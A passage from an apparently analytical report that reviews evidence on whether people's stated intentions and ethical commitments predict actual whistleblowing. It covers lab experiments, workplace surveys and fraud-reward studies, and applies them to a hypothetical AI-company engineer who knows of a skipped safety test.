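People also misjudge what they will feel. In Woodzicka and LaFrance's study, 27% of the women who imagined the interview expected to be angry and only 2% expected to be afraid. Among those who went through it, 16% reported anger and 40% reported at least some fear. One group wrote freely and the other rated a list of moods. A list may prompt people to report more feelings of every kind, but that wouldn't explain why the women who were interviewed reported more fear and less anger. Those who were more afraid were also less likely to challenge the interviewer (r = −0.40), while anger was almost unrelated to whether they did so (r = 0.05). With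 only 25 women, the true correlation for fear could be anywhere from close to zero to about −0.7.

Anger may matter more when the wrong is done to someone else. Julia Sasse, Anna Halmburger and Anna Baumert let participants overhear two experimenters plan to embezzle project money and then do it. Christianity Today reports that 27% of participants intervened, and that angrier participants were more likely to do so. In the engineer's case, the skipped test mainly threatens other people, as the theft did, but she depends on her manager much as an applicant depends on an interviewer.

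Real events are also more ambiguous than descriptions of them. People who read a scenario that lists three harassing questions don't have to work out which details matter. In the actual interview, a fifth of the women asked for clarification, for example "Desirable? In what way?", which allowed for an innocent meaning. Elizabeth Dunn, one of Kawakami's co-authors, told Medical News Today that people who hear a racial slur may reinterpret it as a joke or a harmless remark, which spares them the distress of having witnessed racism. Similarly, an engineer who can't find a test result can easily suppose that another team filed it elsewhere.

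Time pressure explains some of the results but not others. The interviewees had a second or two to respond, and several raised the matter once they had time. Bocchiaro's participants had ten minutes alone, and most still complied. The engineer has eight days, so time pressure alone is unlikely to keep her silent, but she could use those days to persuade herself that the other team ran the test.

### Overestimation and failure to predict

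In all three studies, the forecasters were different people from those observed. The results therefore show that people overestimated defiance as a group, but, like LaPiere's, they can't link one person's words to that person's conduct.

Suppose 1,000 students had both made a forecast and gone through Bocchiaro's experiment, with the same overall rates. About 645 would have predicted that they would report, and 94 would actually have reported. Those totals are compatible with very different relationships between what students predicted and what they did.

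| Who the 94 reporters were | Reported, of the 645 who said they would | Reported, of the 355 who said they would not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All had said they would report | 94 (15%) | 0 (0%) | 0.24 |
| A proportional mix | 61 (9%) | 33 (9%) | 0 |
| None had said they would report | 0 (0%) | 94 (26%) | −0.43 |

The forecasts would be useful in the first case, because the group they identify would include every future reporter, even though 85% of that group would do nothing. They would be worthless in the second. The bottom row is far-fetched, but the published totals don't rule it out.

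The same problem applies to values. Even if most of Bocchiaro's 149 students would have said research ethics mattered to them, the 14 who reported might have cared about it more than the others did.

### Studies that follow the same people

In two online experiments published in 2020, Rachael Goodwin, Jesse Graham and Kristina Diekmann asked people about their intentions and then observed their behavior. Participants first read a scenario in which someone reports sexual harassment at work, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they intended to do the same. They also answered questions about their character. They then joined an online team exercise in which "Steve" and "Emma", both computer programs, introduced themselves. When Emma said she liked surfing, Steve replied with a crude comment about her body. Goodwin writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that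 this test came only about 20 minutes after the question about intentions.

Harvard Kennedy School's research summary, *Good intentions aren't good enough*, reports that 64% of the 118 participants in the first experiment chose 5 or higher on the intention scale, but only 20% of those people confronted Steve. In the second experiment, 66% of 247 participants chose 5 or higher, and 26% of those confronted him. Participants could also report the comment afterward, first in response to a general request for feedback and later in response to a direct question about demeaning remarks.

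The summary gives reporting rates for those who intended to report and for everyone, so readers can estimate the rates for people with weaker intentions.

| | Intended to report | Weaker or no intention |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general request for feedback | 26% | 23% |
| Experiment 1, direct question | 49% | 60% |
| Experiment 2, general request for feedback | 39% | 21% |
| Experiment 2, direct question | 73% | 52% |

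In the first experiment, people's intentions barely predicted whether they would report. In the second, the correlations were about 0.2. The average correlation across both experiments, weighted by sample size, is slightly above 0.1, far below the 0.42 that Conner and Norman found in studies mostly of health behavior. Part of the difference may arise because the question was about reporting at work, while the test was a chat among strangers. Splitting a seven-point scale into two groups also loses information.

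The wording of the invitation had a larger effect than intention did. When the researchers asked directly about demeaning remarks, the share of all participants who reported Steve rose from 25% to 53% in the first experiment and from 33% to 66% in the second. Many people who would not volunteer the information gave it when asked. An AI company may therefore learn more by asking each engineer before a release, "Do you know of any required test that has no result?" than by waiting for reports.

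Some measures of character did predict behavior. People who scored higher on moral courage, meaning willingness to stand up for a just cause despite the risks, were more likely to confront or report Steve, and people who scored higher on narcissism were less likely to. In the second experiment, which also measured moral values, participants who cared more about fairness were more likely to act, and those who cared more about loyalty were less likely to. An engineer may sincerely hold both values, and a survey about safety alone would not measure the loyalty that keeps her from speaking up.

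A larger dataset gave similar results. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, pooled six online studies in which participants watched a powerful player keep money he could have shared, take more from others and exclude some of them from any payout. Participants could send him a message that everyone would see, at the risk of losing their own payout. Three other players had already stayed silent. In five of the studies, participants filled in a questionnaire on moral courage before the game, and in three of those the gap was about 10 to 14 days.

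Questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.24 with sending a message. The odds of sending one rose by a factor of 2.18 for each standard deviation on the moral courage scale. The model's estimated chance of objecting was roughly 35% for a person with average scores and 54% for a person one standard deviation higher on moral courage. Generosity scores did not significantly predict objecting.

The questionnaire was mainly about conduct, with items such as "I openly question the decisions of authorities or superiors." Answering such an item is closer to describing one's own record than to agreeing that safety matters. The stakes were also tiny. Nobody could win more than $1.25 or €1.25, and in half of the studies participants knew that the other players were fictitious. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 between a short questionnaire and a single decision is respectable, because single decisions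 are unreliable measures. Binder and colleagues cite research on economic games in which people's choices correlated at only 0.36 with their own choices about four months later.

### From students to employees

Most participants in the forecasting experiments were students, and few had anything to lose. Bocchiaro's participants could stop at any time without penalty, made their decision alone, and were protecting their own friends. Employees usually face harder conditions, which suggests fewer would act. Woodzicka and LaFrance's interviewees are a partial exception because they believed a job depended on the interview. None of them refused to answer.

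Other differences should make the engineer more likely to speak up. She understands the danger better than a student who is hearing about sensory deprivation for the first time, she can consult colleagues, and the possible harm is far greater. A student may also assume that a university would never allow a truly dangerous study, and so see little harm in writing the message. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

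Small changes in the situation can also shift the rates a lot. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever that person failed a trial. Only 30% obeyed to the end. The victim was present and the demands gradually got worse, whereas the students in Amsterdam only had to write a cheerful message to friends who were elsewhere. Someone at an AI company who signs a summary of test results is also far from anyone the model might harm.

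For these reasons, 9.4% is a poor estimate of how many AI staff would report a skipped test. The tendency to overestimate one's own resistance seems more likely to apply to AI staff, since it appears in experiments involving an unethical researcher, a harassing interviewer and a racist stranger, and among nurses in a hospital experiment on medication orders.

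## Whistleblowing at work: what people say they would report and what they report

Employees who find wrongdoing at their own company usually have more to lose than the volunteers in these experiments did, so research on workplace whistleblowing should be a better guide to what the engineer will do. But most of it concerns what people say they would do. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the factors linked to whistleblowing intentions. In 117 of them, researchers described a case of wrongdoing and asked people whether they would report it. In another 70 they asked for general views, and in only 30 did they ask about real events. The review covered research on intentions, which explains some of the imbalance, but real whistleblowers are also hard to find. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) cites two researchers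 who needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

### What goes with intentions and what goes with reports

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to compare the factors associated with intending to report wrongdoing and with actually reporting it. Characteristics of the person, the organization and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to actual reports.

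| Factor | Intention to report | Actual reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of retaliation | Weaker intention | No relationship |
| Job satisfaction | No relationship (r = −0.01) | More reporting (r = 0.19) |
| Higher job level | Stronger intention | More reporting |
| Climate that favors whistleblowing | Stronger intention | More reporting |
| Older age | Stronger intention | Too few studies |

The results for moral judgment were less clear. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites the meta-analysis as one of three reviews in which the link between personal moral values and whistleblowing varied between studies and settings.

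Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found only two studies that measured both whether people intended to report wrongdoing and whether they had reported it. The average correlation between intention and reporting was 0.05. Taken at face value, this means that people's stated intentions barely predict whether they report.

Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriateness of Research Design*, explain why the meta-analysis's result should not be taken at face value. In one of the included studies, fast-food workers said whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away an order of French fries, and whether they had reported anyone for this in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but the workers stated their intentions after the behavior those intentions were supposed to predict. A worker who had reported a colleague, suffered for it and resolved never to do so again would lower the correlation,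 even if they had intended to report beforehand. There is some evidence that this happens. In a 2009 study of bank employees, those who had blown the whistle before were less inclined to do so in a hypothetical case (r = −0.20).

The order of events may also explain the odd result for retaliation. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a 1984 study by Marcia Miceli and Janet Near, which the meta-analysis included. Federal employees said how confident they were that they could report wrongdoing without retaliation, and whether they had seen and reported any in the past year. Those who had gone outside their organization expected the most retaliation, followed by silent witnesses, internal reporters and people who had seen nothing. The external whistleblowers may have expected retaliation because they had already experienced it, so their answers don't measure how afraid they were when they decided to report.

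Job satisfaction is similarly hard to interpret. People who reported wrongdoing and still work for the same organization may be satisfied because it treated them well, and a staff survey misses those it drove out. An AI company that surveyed its staff about safety attitudes and past reports at the same time would also miss people who had left, and it couldn't tell whether the attitudes came before the reports. An engineer whose warning had delayed a release might care more about safety afterward, or might have become cynical and express less commitment to it.

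In August 2012, Bjørkelo and Bye found 40 publications that cited the meta-analysis. Fifteen had measured intentions to report and eight had measured actual reporting, but none had linked the two. They also knew of no published field study that had measured possible predictors first and reporting later. Researchers still study intentions without measuring actual reporting, as in *Predictors of Whistleblowing Intention* (2025).

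Studies measure the intention to report in different ways. In some, people say whether they would feel obliged to report, and in others, how hard they would try. In one study, accountants said how likely a character in a story was to report.

### Real and hypothetical cases in China, Germany and Russia

Oelrich used one questionnaire for both real and hypothetical cases. The 1,416 employees who answered it in 2017 worked in China, Germany or Russia at companies with at least 100 staff. They first said whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current workplace. Those who had suspected one said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

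Of the 1,168 people who answered these questions, 233, or about a fifth, had faced a real case. Oelrich coded a real report as 5 and silence as 1 to put both groups on the same scale. The mean was 2.70 for real decisions and 3.35 for hypothetical ones. Since every real answer was either 1 or 5, a mean of 2.70 implies that (2.70 − 1) / 4, or about 42%, of the people who had faced a real case reported it.

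The hypothetical mean can't be converted into a percentage, because people could choose the points in between. More than a third apparently chose "undecided," judging by how much smaller the sample was in an analysis that excluded this answer. For the mean to be 3.35, between 55% and 80% of the others must have leaned toward reporting. That is more than the 42% who did report, but the undecided group makes the size of the gap uncertain. In a real case, someone who stays undecided doesn't report, so if the engineer is still undecided when the eight days are up, the model goes out without the test.

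The 42% figure is close to Gallup's 40%, but it may be too low. The question covered only people's current company, so people who had lost a job for reporting a crime there could not be counted as having reported it.

Everyone also rated three fears: that reporting would harm them at work, that nobody would investigate properly, and that their identity would not stay confidential. For each additional point of fear, scores were 0.32 lower in real cases and 0.08 lower in hypothetical ones. The 0.32 difference in real cases is equivalent to 8 percentage points, so the most fearful witnesses would be about 32 percentage points less likely to report than the least fearful.

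Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. This fits the job interview experiment, in which few women expected to be afraid and many were. But the coding exaggerates the difference between real and hypothetical cases. Real answers could only be at the ends of the scale, so they varied more than hypothetical ones (a standard deviation of 1.98 against 1.14), which makes the coefficient for real cases larger. Dividing each coefficient by the matching standard deviation gives −0.16 for real cases and −0.07 for hypothetical ones, so fear mattered about twice as much in real cases, not four times as much.

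Oelrich also ran logistic regressions, which are better suited to yes-or-no outcomes. These gave different results depending on which hypothetical answers counted.

| Decision | Coefficient for fear | Difference from real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.40 | |
| Hypothetical, everyone except the undecided | −0.10 | Significant |
| Hypothetical, only "very likely" and "very unlikely" | −0.35 | Not significant |

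One possible reason is that people who feel sure of what they would do have already taken their fears into account. If so, a company would learn more from the share of staff who say they would "very likely" report than from an average that includes less certain answers. But only 229 people gave such firm answers, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The witnesses also rated their fear after the event, when those who had kept quiet had a reason to remember being afraid.

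Compliance measures were more consistently linked to reporting. Oelrich counted five: a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training, and two likely sanctions for a colleague who took a bribe. In real cases, the reporting rate was about 15 percentage points higher for each additional measure. People at companies with more of these measures were no less afraid of retaliation, so if the measures encouraged reporting, they probably did so in another way, perhaps by making it clear whom to tell.

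Other factors were associated only with intentions to report. Older employees said they were more likely to report but had not done so significantly more often. Russians had weaker intentions than Germans, but the two groups did not differ significantly in actual reporting. An AI company that compared its offices or age groups by stated intentions could easily misjudge which groups would speak up.

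The two groups may not be fully comparable. Oelrich reports that they did not differ significantly in characteristics such as gender, age and position, but in the published correlations the witnesses were somewhat more likely to be men. The witnesses had also, by definition, worked somewhere they suspected of serious crime. Employees at companies with less wrongdoing may have imagined reporting to honest managers, which would make them more willing to report.

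Different people answered the two versions, as in the forecasting experiments. Oelrich also did not ask participants how much ethics mattered to them, so the study can't show whether stated commitment predicts reporting.

### Concern for others and loyalty among federal employees

Dungan and colleagues came closer to testing stated commitment. They used a 2010 survey that asked 42,020 US federal employees about their work, their values and any wrongdoing they had seen. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone who might be able to act, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a journalist, and 1,312 had not reported it. The reporting rate was 57%, but the researchers left out 601 people who had told only friends, family, co-workers or someone they did not specify.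 If those 601 are counted as not reporting, the rate is 48%.

In earlier work on the conflict between fairness and loyalty, the researchers found that people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to blow the whistle, and that experimentally encouraging people to favor fairness increased actual reporting in an online marketplace. The federal survey had no scale for fairness as a value, so they used a scale of concern for people outside one's own group. Employees rated their agreement with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me." Such statements are close to the general commitments that an AI company's staff survey would record.

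The loyalty measure was more specific. Employees said how much certain worries, such as harming the agency's reputation, having trouble with co-workers or seeming disloyal, would influence them if they saw wrongdoing tomorrow.

The researchers then tested 14 factors together, so each result below is adjusted for the other 13. The coefficients for intention are in standard deviations. An odds ratio above 1 means people with higher scores were more likely to have reported, and one below 1 means they were less likely.

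| Factor | Stated intention (coefficient) | Actual reporting (odds ratio per point) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.12 | 1.32 |
| Loyalty | −0.19 | 0.88 |
| Knowing what oversight bodies do | 0.06 | 1.16 |
| Seeing the organization as fair | −0.02 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| Training in how to report | 0.00 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.83 |
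| Importance of protection and anonymity | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.85 |
| Fear of reprisal | −0.07 | 1.00 (not significant) |

Of the 14 factors, concern for others had the strongest link with actual reporting. In a group where 57% report, one more point on the five-point scale for concern for others would raise the rate to about 64%, while one more point for concern about loyalty would lower it to about 54%. When the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost, the effect of concern for others remained significant, but the effect of loyalty became marginal.

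This is some of the best evidence that what people profess about ethics is related to whether they report, though it also suggests that the relationship is weak. An odds ratio of 1.32 here corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13, so concern for others would account for less than 2% of the variation in reporting. Knowing what the oversight bodies do and working somewhere that seems fair had effects about half as large, but a company can probably change these more easily than its employees' values.

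Doubts about the evidence or the seriousness of the problem had almost no connection with whether people said they would report it, but they reduced actual reporting. As in the job interview experiment, real cases leave more room for doubt than descriptions do.

Among federal employees, as in the 2005 meta-analysis, fear of reprisal was related to intentions but not to reports, which conflicts with Oelrich's results. This may be because Oelrich asked witnesses what they had feared at the time, while the federal employees said how much fear would affect a future decision. The federal analysis also treated the wish for protection and anonymity as a separate factor, which may have accounted for some of the effect of fear. Oelrich's question relies on memory, but it is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, so the federal result is not a good reason to dismiss fear of retaliation.

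The federal data are also a limited guide to the engineer's case, because about 60% of the wrongdoing involved waste, such as badly managed programs, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. Concern for others might matter more when a failure could kill people, but these results can't show whether it does.

As in most of this research, employees described their values after they had decided whether to report. Someone who has reported a corrupt supervisor may come to see themselves as a person who stands up for others, and someone who kept quiet may emphasize loyalty. Dungan and colleagues tried to address this problem in a second study of 150 US workers, who answered questions about their values before learning that the study was about whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were the only significant predictors of whether they said they would report. But this study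 measured only intentions, so it doesn't rule out self-justification among the federal whistleblowers.

The same workers rated how well each of the 14 factors would predict whether their colleagues would report. They ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, well below fear of reprisal and the fairness of the organization. Managers who share these intuitions may underestimate how much loyalty keeps their staff from speaking up.

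A study that measured values first and reporting later would be much more convincing, but it would need about 460 witnesses to wrongdoing to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13. If one employee in ten sees wrongdoing in a year, as in the federal survey, researchers would need to follow roughly 4,600 people for a year and link each person's answers to their later conduct.

### Why morality looks like an inconsistent predictor

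In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, Vadera, Aguilera and Caza (2009) list personal morality, age, gender, length of service and attachment to the organization as inconsistent predictors of whistleblowing. In one study they describe, managers with stronger moral views about fraud were more likely to say they would report minor cases, but middle managers with stronger views were less likely to say so.

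A weak effect would produce some of this inconsistency by itself. The median study in Nicholls and colleagues' review had about 225 participants. If the true correlation were 0.13, studies of that size would find a significant result only about half the time, so reviewers would see a mix of positive and null findings. Chance explains findings in the opposite direction less well.

Differences between intentions and behavior probably contribute too. Nicholls and colleagues found that moral reasoning, moral conviction and moral courage were all associated with stronger intentions to report, and twelve studies found the same for favorable attitudes toward whistleblowing. Evidence on behavior is scarcer and less consistent. In a 1984 experiment, 32 undergraduates took a test of moral reasoning and later read articles in which a professor had supposedly made mistakes. Students with higher scores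 were more likely to point out the mistakes. In a 1991 experiment, students saw a research assistant apparently do something wrong, and those who scored higher on moral reasoning were less likely to report it. Both experiments measured how people reason about moral problems, and someone can reason well about a dilemma without caring much about it.

The effect of loyalty is also less clear than the federal results suggest. Employees devoted to their organization may keep quiet or speak up to protect it. Vadera and colleagues describe a survey of 613 management accountants in which those moderately committed to their organization had stronger intentions to report than those with little or very strong commitment. Dungan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior. Many people join AI companies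 because they believe in the mission, and a strong belief could lead the engineer to speak up or to keep quiet.

A more dependable predictor is whether people see reporting as part of their job. Vadera and colleagues found that this was consistently related to whistleblowing, including in research on employees who had reported their peers. An AI company might therefore learn more by asking employees, "Is it your job to report a missing test?" than by asking whether safety matters. An engineer who thinks this is the testing team's job may say nothing, even if she cares a great deal about safety.

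Expecting to succeed also matters. In a 2012 study that Bjørkelo and Bye describe, people who thought they had leverage were more likely to have reported (odds ratio 2.34). Having a proactive personality had a weaker association with reporting (odds ratio 1.43). But the researchers measured leverage afterward, and people whose reports had worked would naturally remember having had it.

The people around a witness also affect the decision to report. In the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, the management researcher David Mayer says his findings contradict the conventional view that employees speak up because of their personal characteristics. He found that supervisors and co-workers played a critical role. This need not conflict with the federal data, which suggest that both character and surroundings matter.

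The witness's relationship with the wrongdoer also matters. In the 2005 meta-analysis, people had stronger intentions to report someone they were close to, which reviewers at first found puzzling. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants and separated personal closeness from closeness in rank. Intentions to report were 0.46 standard deviations weaker when the wrongdoer was a friend or someone similar, and 0.34 standard deviations stronger when the wrongdoer was near the witness's own level. The engineer likes her manager, and he outranks her, so both effects would discourage her from reporting him. She might report a stranger at her own level with much less hesitation, and a survey question that doesn't mention who is responsible would not measure this difference.

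### Why whistleblowers' motives can't predict who will report

Well-known whistleblowers seem to offer stronger evidence for the importance of ethics. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) chose 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker looked for each person's motives in interviews and news reports, and recorded a motive only when the evidence seemed good enough.

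Beri and Baker found that at least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had a moral motive. The evidence for the other four was unclear. At least ten of the 30 had a grudge and at least eight had a financial motive, while only two definitely acted for moral reasons alone.

Among whistleblowers, 87% had moral motives. A company can't work out from this what share of its morally committed employees would report wrongdoing, because the 87% leaves out people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent.

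Suppose that 300 people had seen wrongdoing like that in the 30 cases, that 30 of them reported it, and that the four unclear cases had no moral motive. How well someone's morals predicted whether they would report would then depend entirely on the morals of the 270 who stayed silent.

| Silent witnesses with strong morals | Reporting rate, strong morals | Reporting rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| 135 of 270 (50%) | 16% | 3% |
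| 234 of 270 (87%) | 10% | 10% |
| 262 of 270 (97%) | 9% | 33% |

Strong morals would be a useful predictor of reporting in the first row and useless in the second, and in the third, people with strong morals would be less likely to report. All three rows are compatible with the same 26 moral whistleblowers. The third is possible because when nearly everyone in a group professes strong morals, as may be true of safety staff at an AI company, most of those who report will profess them too, even if this has nothing to do with why they reported.

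Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only people who had reported, and that their sample favors famous cases. They also took notes on colleagues who had kept quiet, but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish. They support their finding with a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Everyone in that study had also reported, so it too lacks a comparison with people who kept quiet.

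Even with a good sample of silent witnesses, researchers could not compare them with whistleblowers on motives for reporting, because only the whistleblowers reported. They would have to compare something that both groups have, such as how much they say they care about others. Dungan and colleagues did this with the federal employees, so their modest odds ratio is better evidence about prediction than the 87%.

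A moral motive also doesn't show that a person was committed to ethics beforehand. An accountant who had never thought much about business ethics might discover that her employer was cheating pensioners and report it because she was appalled. A survey taken a month earlier might still have ranked her commitment to ethics near the lowest on the staff. Beri and Baker tried to allow for whistleblowers' interest in appearing selfless, for example by comparing several accounts of each case. This makes their conclusions about motives more credible, but it can't show what the whistleblowers would have said about ethics before they knew of any wrongdoing.

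## Finance: what rewards, job risk and access to evidence do to reporting

If more people report fraud after a court ruling raises the reward for exposing it, the money probably explains the increase, or something else that changed at the time, because their ethics presumably stayed the same. Research on corporate fraud includes several such comparisons, which give some idea of how much reporting depends on rewards, job risk and access to evidence. None of the researchers asked employees about their ethical commitments beforehand, so they couldn't compare the influence of money and ethics directly.

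### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out most of those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. The frauds remain alleged because companies usually settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing. For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem. For the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media usually call the whistleblower.

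The company's own managers or directors revealed the problem in 64 of the cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152 (17%), more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22, auditors 16, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 10.

The 17% is the share of cases that employees exposed, not the share of employees who reported a fraud they knew about. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most of the 126 cases that someone else exposed, some employees probably knew but didn't speak out publicly. Some of them may have raised the problem internally without success.

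Employees did well at exposing fraud partly because they come across evidence in their normal work, while short sellers have to search for it. The researchers compared ten types of possible whistleblower and estimated that those without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, and those with a financial incentive were 23 points more likely. These estimates are crude, because only short sellers and healthcare employees counted as having a financial incentive. When the researchers gave more weight to larger frauds, the effect of access was no longer statistically significant.

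### Healthcare employees and the False Claims Act

Healthcare employees were relevant because of the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep between 15% and 30% of any money recovered. The law matters most in industries that do a lot of business with the government, and healthcare is one of the largest of these.

Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 17 cases, the true healthcare figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

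Attributing the gap to rewards assumes that healthcare resembles other industries in every other relevant way. Dyck and colleagues checked three alternative explanations. Their filters removed a smaller share of lawsuits in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471), which suggests that rewards had not attracted more baseless accusations. Employees in regulated industries were not significantly more likely to expose fraud, as they would be if regulation made them more sensitive to wrongdoing. Employees did expose more frauds in industries with fewer layers of management, where more of them may see what executives do, but the healthcare gap remained after the researchers accounted for this.

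Even with the check on regulated industries, employees' values may explain some of the 27-point gap. The check groups hospitals with banks, railroads and power companies, and people who choose to work in healthcare may care more than bankers do about the harm a fraud causes. But the comparison group probably includes some defense contractors, whose employees can also earn rewards under the Act, and this would make the gap look too small.

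### What reporting cost employees and auditors

Dyck and colleagues could name 17 of the employee whistleblowers, and in ten other cases the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the named whistleblowers, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of Time magazine and received a settlement, but his co-workers shunned him and he said he wouldn't do it again. Jim Alderson lost his job at the hospital company Quorum and lived in five towns over the next ten years. His suit eventually brought him a reward of $70 million.

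Auditors also have inside access, and their job is to check a company's accounts, but they exposed only about one in ten of the 152 frauds. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% when someone else from outside the company's management exposed it. They did not gain significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

In 2002, after the scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, new US rules gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud and took away management's power to hire and fire them. Auditors exposed 7 of the 114 frauds (6%) that ended before the main reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and 9 of the 38 (24%) that ended after it. Auditors' principles probably didn't change enough in a few years to explain that increase. But we can't tell from these figures which change mattered, because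 several happened at once, including changes to auditors' legal liability and the fear caused by the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protected employees from dismissal for reporting fraud, but the share of frauds exposed by employees afterwards fell from 18% to 13%. Much of this drop reflects growth in the share exposed by auditors. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share fell from 20% to 17%, and the later figure is based on five cases. Dyck and colleagues suggest that legal protection may do little for someone whose colleagues stop speaking to them, or whose employer goes bankrupt after the fraud comes out. The engineer with the missing test could likewise lose her manager's friendship even if the law protected her job.

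### When courts raised the reward

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a better way to separate rewards from ethics. It covers 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Each regional US appeals court sets rules for the district courts in its circuit. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, three appeals courts issued rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive. The 2002 ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint.

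The researchers compared the change in lawsuits at the affected courts with the change at other courts over the same period. This removes the effects of fixed regional differences and national trends. The ruling on damages applied to one group of states, and people there are unlikely to have become more ethical at the same time.

Lawsuits rose by 6.9%. The average court received about three a year, so this is roughly one extra lawsuit per court every four or five years. The government spent longer investigating cases at the affected courts, and a slightly larger share of those cases settled, so the extra suits don't seem to have been mostly frivolous. Whistleblowers can sometimes choose where to sue, but lawsuits at other courts did not fall, which suggests the increase wasn't just cases moving to friendlier courts.

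This apparently small effect doesn't show how much money matters in general. The rulings increased a reward that was already large, and nobody knows how much larger each potential whistleblower thought it had become. The study also counts lawsuits, not witnesses, so a rise of 6.9% could mean that slightly more witnesses came forward or that lawyers became more willing to take their cases.

Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards lead employees to go straight to the government without giving their employer a chance to fix the problem, which is a common objection to rewards. The share of employee whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall after the rulings.

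Whistleblowers said their companies ignored 60% of the allegations they had first raised internally, tried to cover up 10% and investigated 6%. Employees said they were fired in 37% of cases, and only about a fifth of cases involved no retaliation. These figures exaggerate how badly companies usually respond, because employees have little reason to sue when the company fixes the problem.

The long-term costs were smaller than the 82% in the earlier study might suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was between 7.3% and 8.6% lower, a loss of up to $6,500. But the researchers inferred income from the neighborhood where each person lived, so someone who took a large pay cut and stayed in the same house would appear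 to have lost little.

They estimate the expected reward at about $140,000 by multiplying the 18.5% chance of a settlement, the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's typical 20% share. But more than four in five whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who are paid wait about four years. An employee with savings might accept that gamble when an equally ethical colleague with a mortgage might not. The gamble would be worse still for AI staff with valuable unvested shares to lose.

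### Rewards from the SEC

The SEC runs a separate program for violations of securities law. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025 (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, counted more than $88 million in awards to 25 people for fiscal 2026 as of August 2026.

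Annual totals this uneven make it hard for a potential whistleblower to guess how much a report might pay. The rules also encourage people to report early and internally. The SEC can increase an award for someone who used the company's own channels and reduce it for unreasonable delay, as it did with eight awards in fiscal 2025.

Neither program would clearly cover the engineer's missing test. She might qualify for an SEC award if the company had told investors that it ran every safety test, or for a False Claims Act reward if it had made the same false claim to sell the model to a government agency. If the company had only broken its own safety policy, she would probably get nothing from either. The evidence on rewards is therefore more useful for judging what a new law could do than for predicting whether she would report now.

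### Does payment crowd out moral motives?

Some researchers worry that paying people to report could weaken their moral reasons for doing so, an effect called motivational crowding. ASIS International (2018), an association of security professionals, describes a study that set out to test this idea. An engineer who would have reported a danger because it was right might hesitate if she thought her colleagues would accuse her of doing it for money. Setting a minimum amount for rewards could also lead employees to conclude that nobody cares about smaller frauds. The US tax authority's program, for example, pays only when at least $2 million is in dispute.

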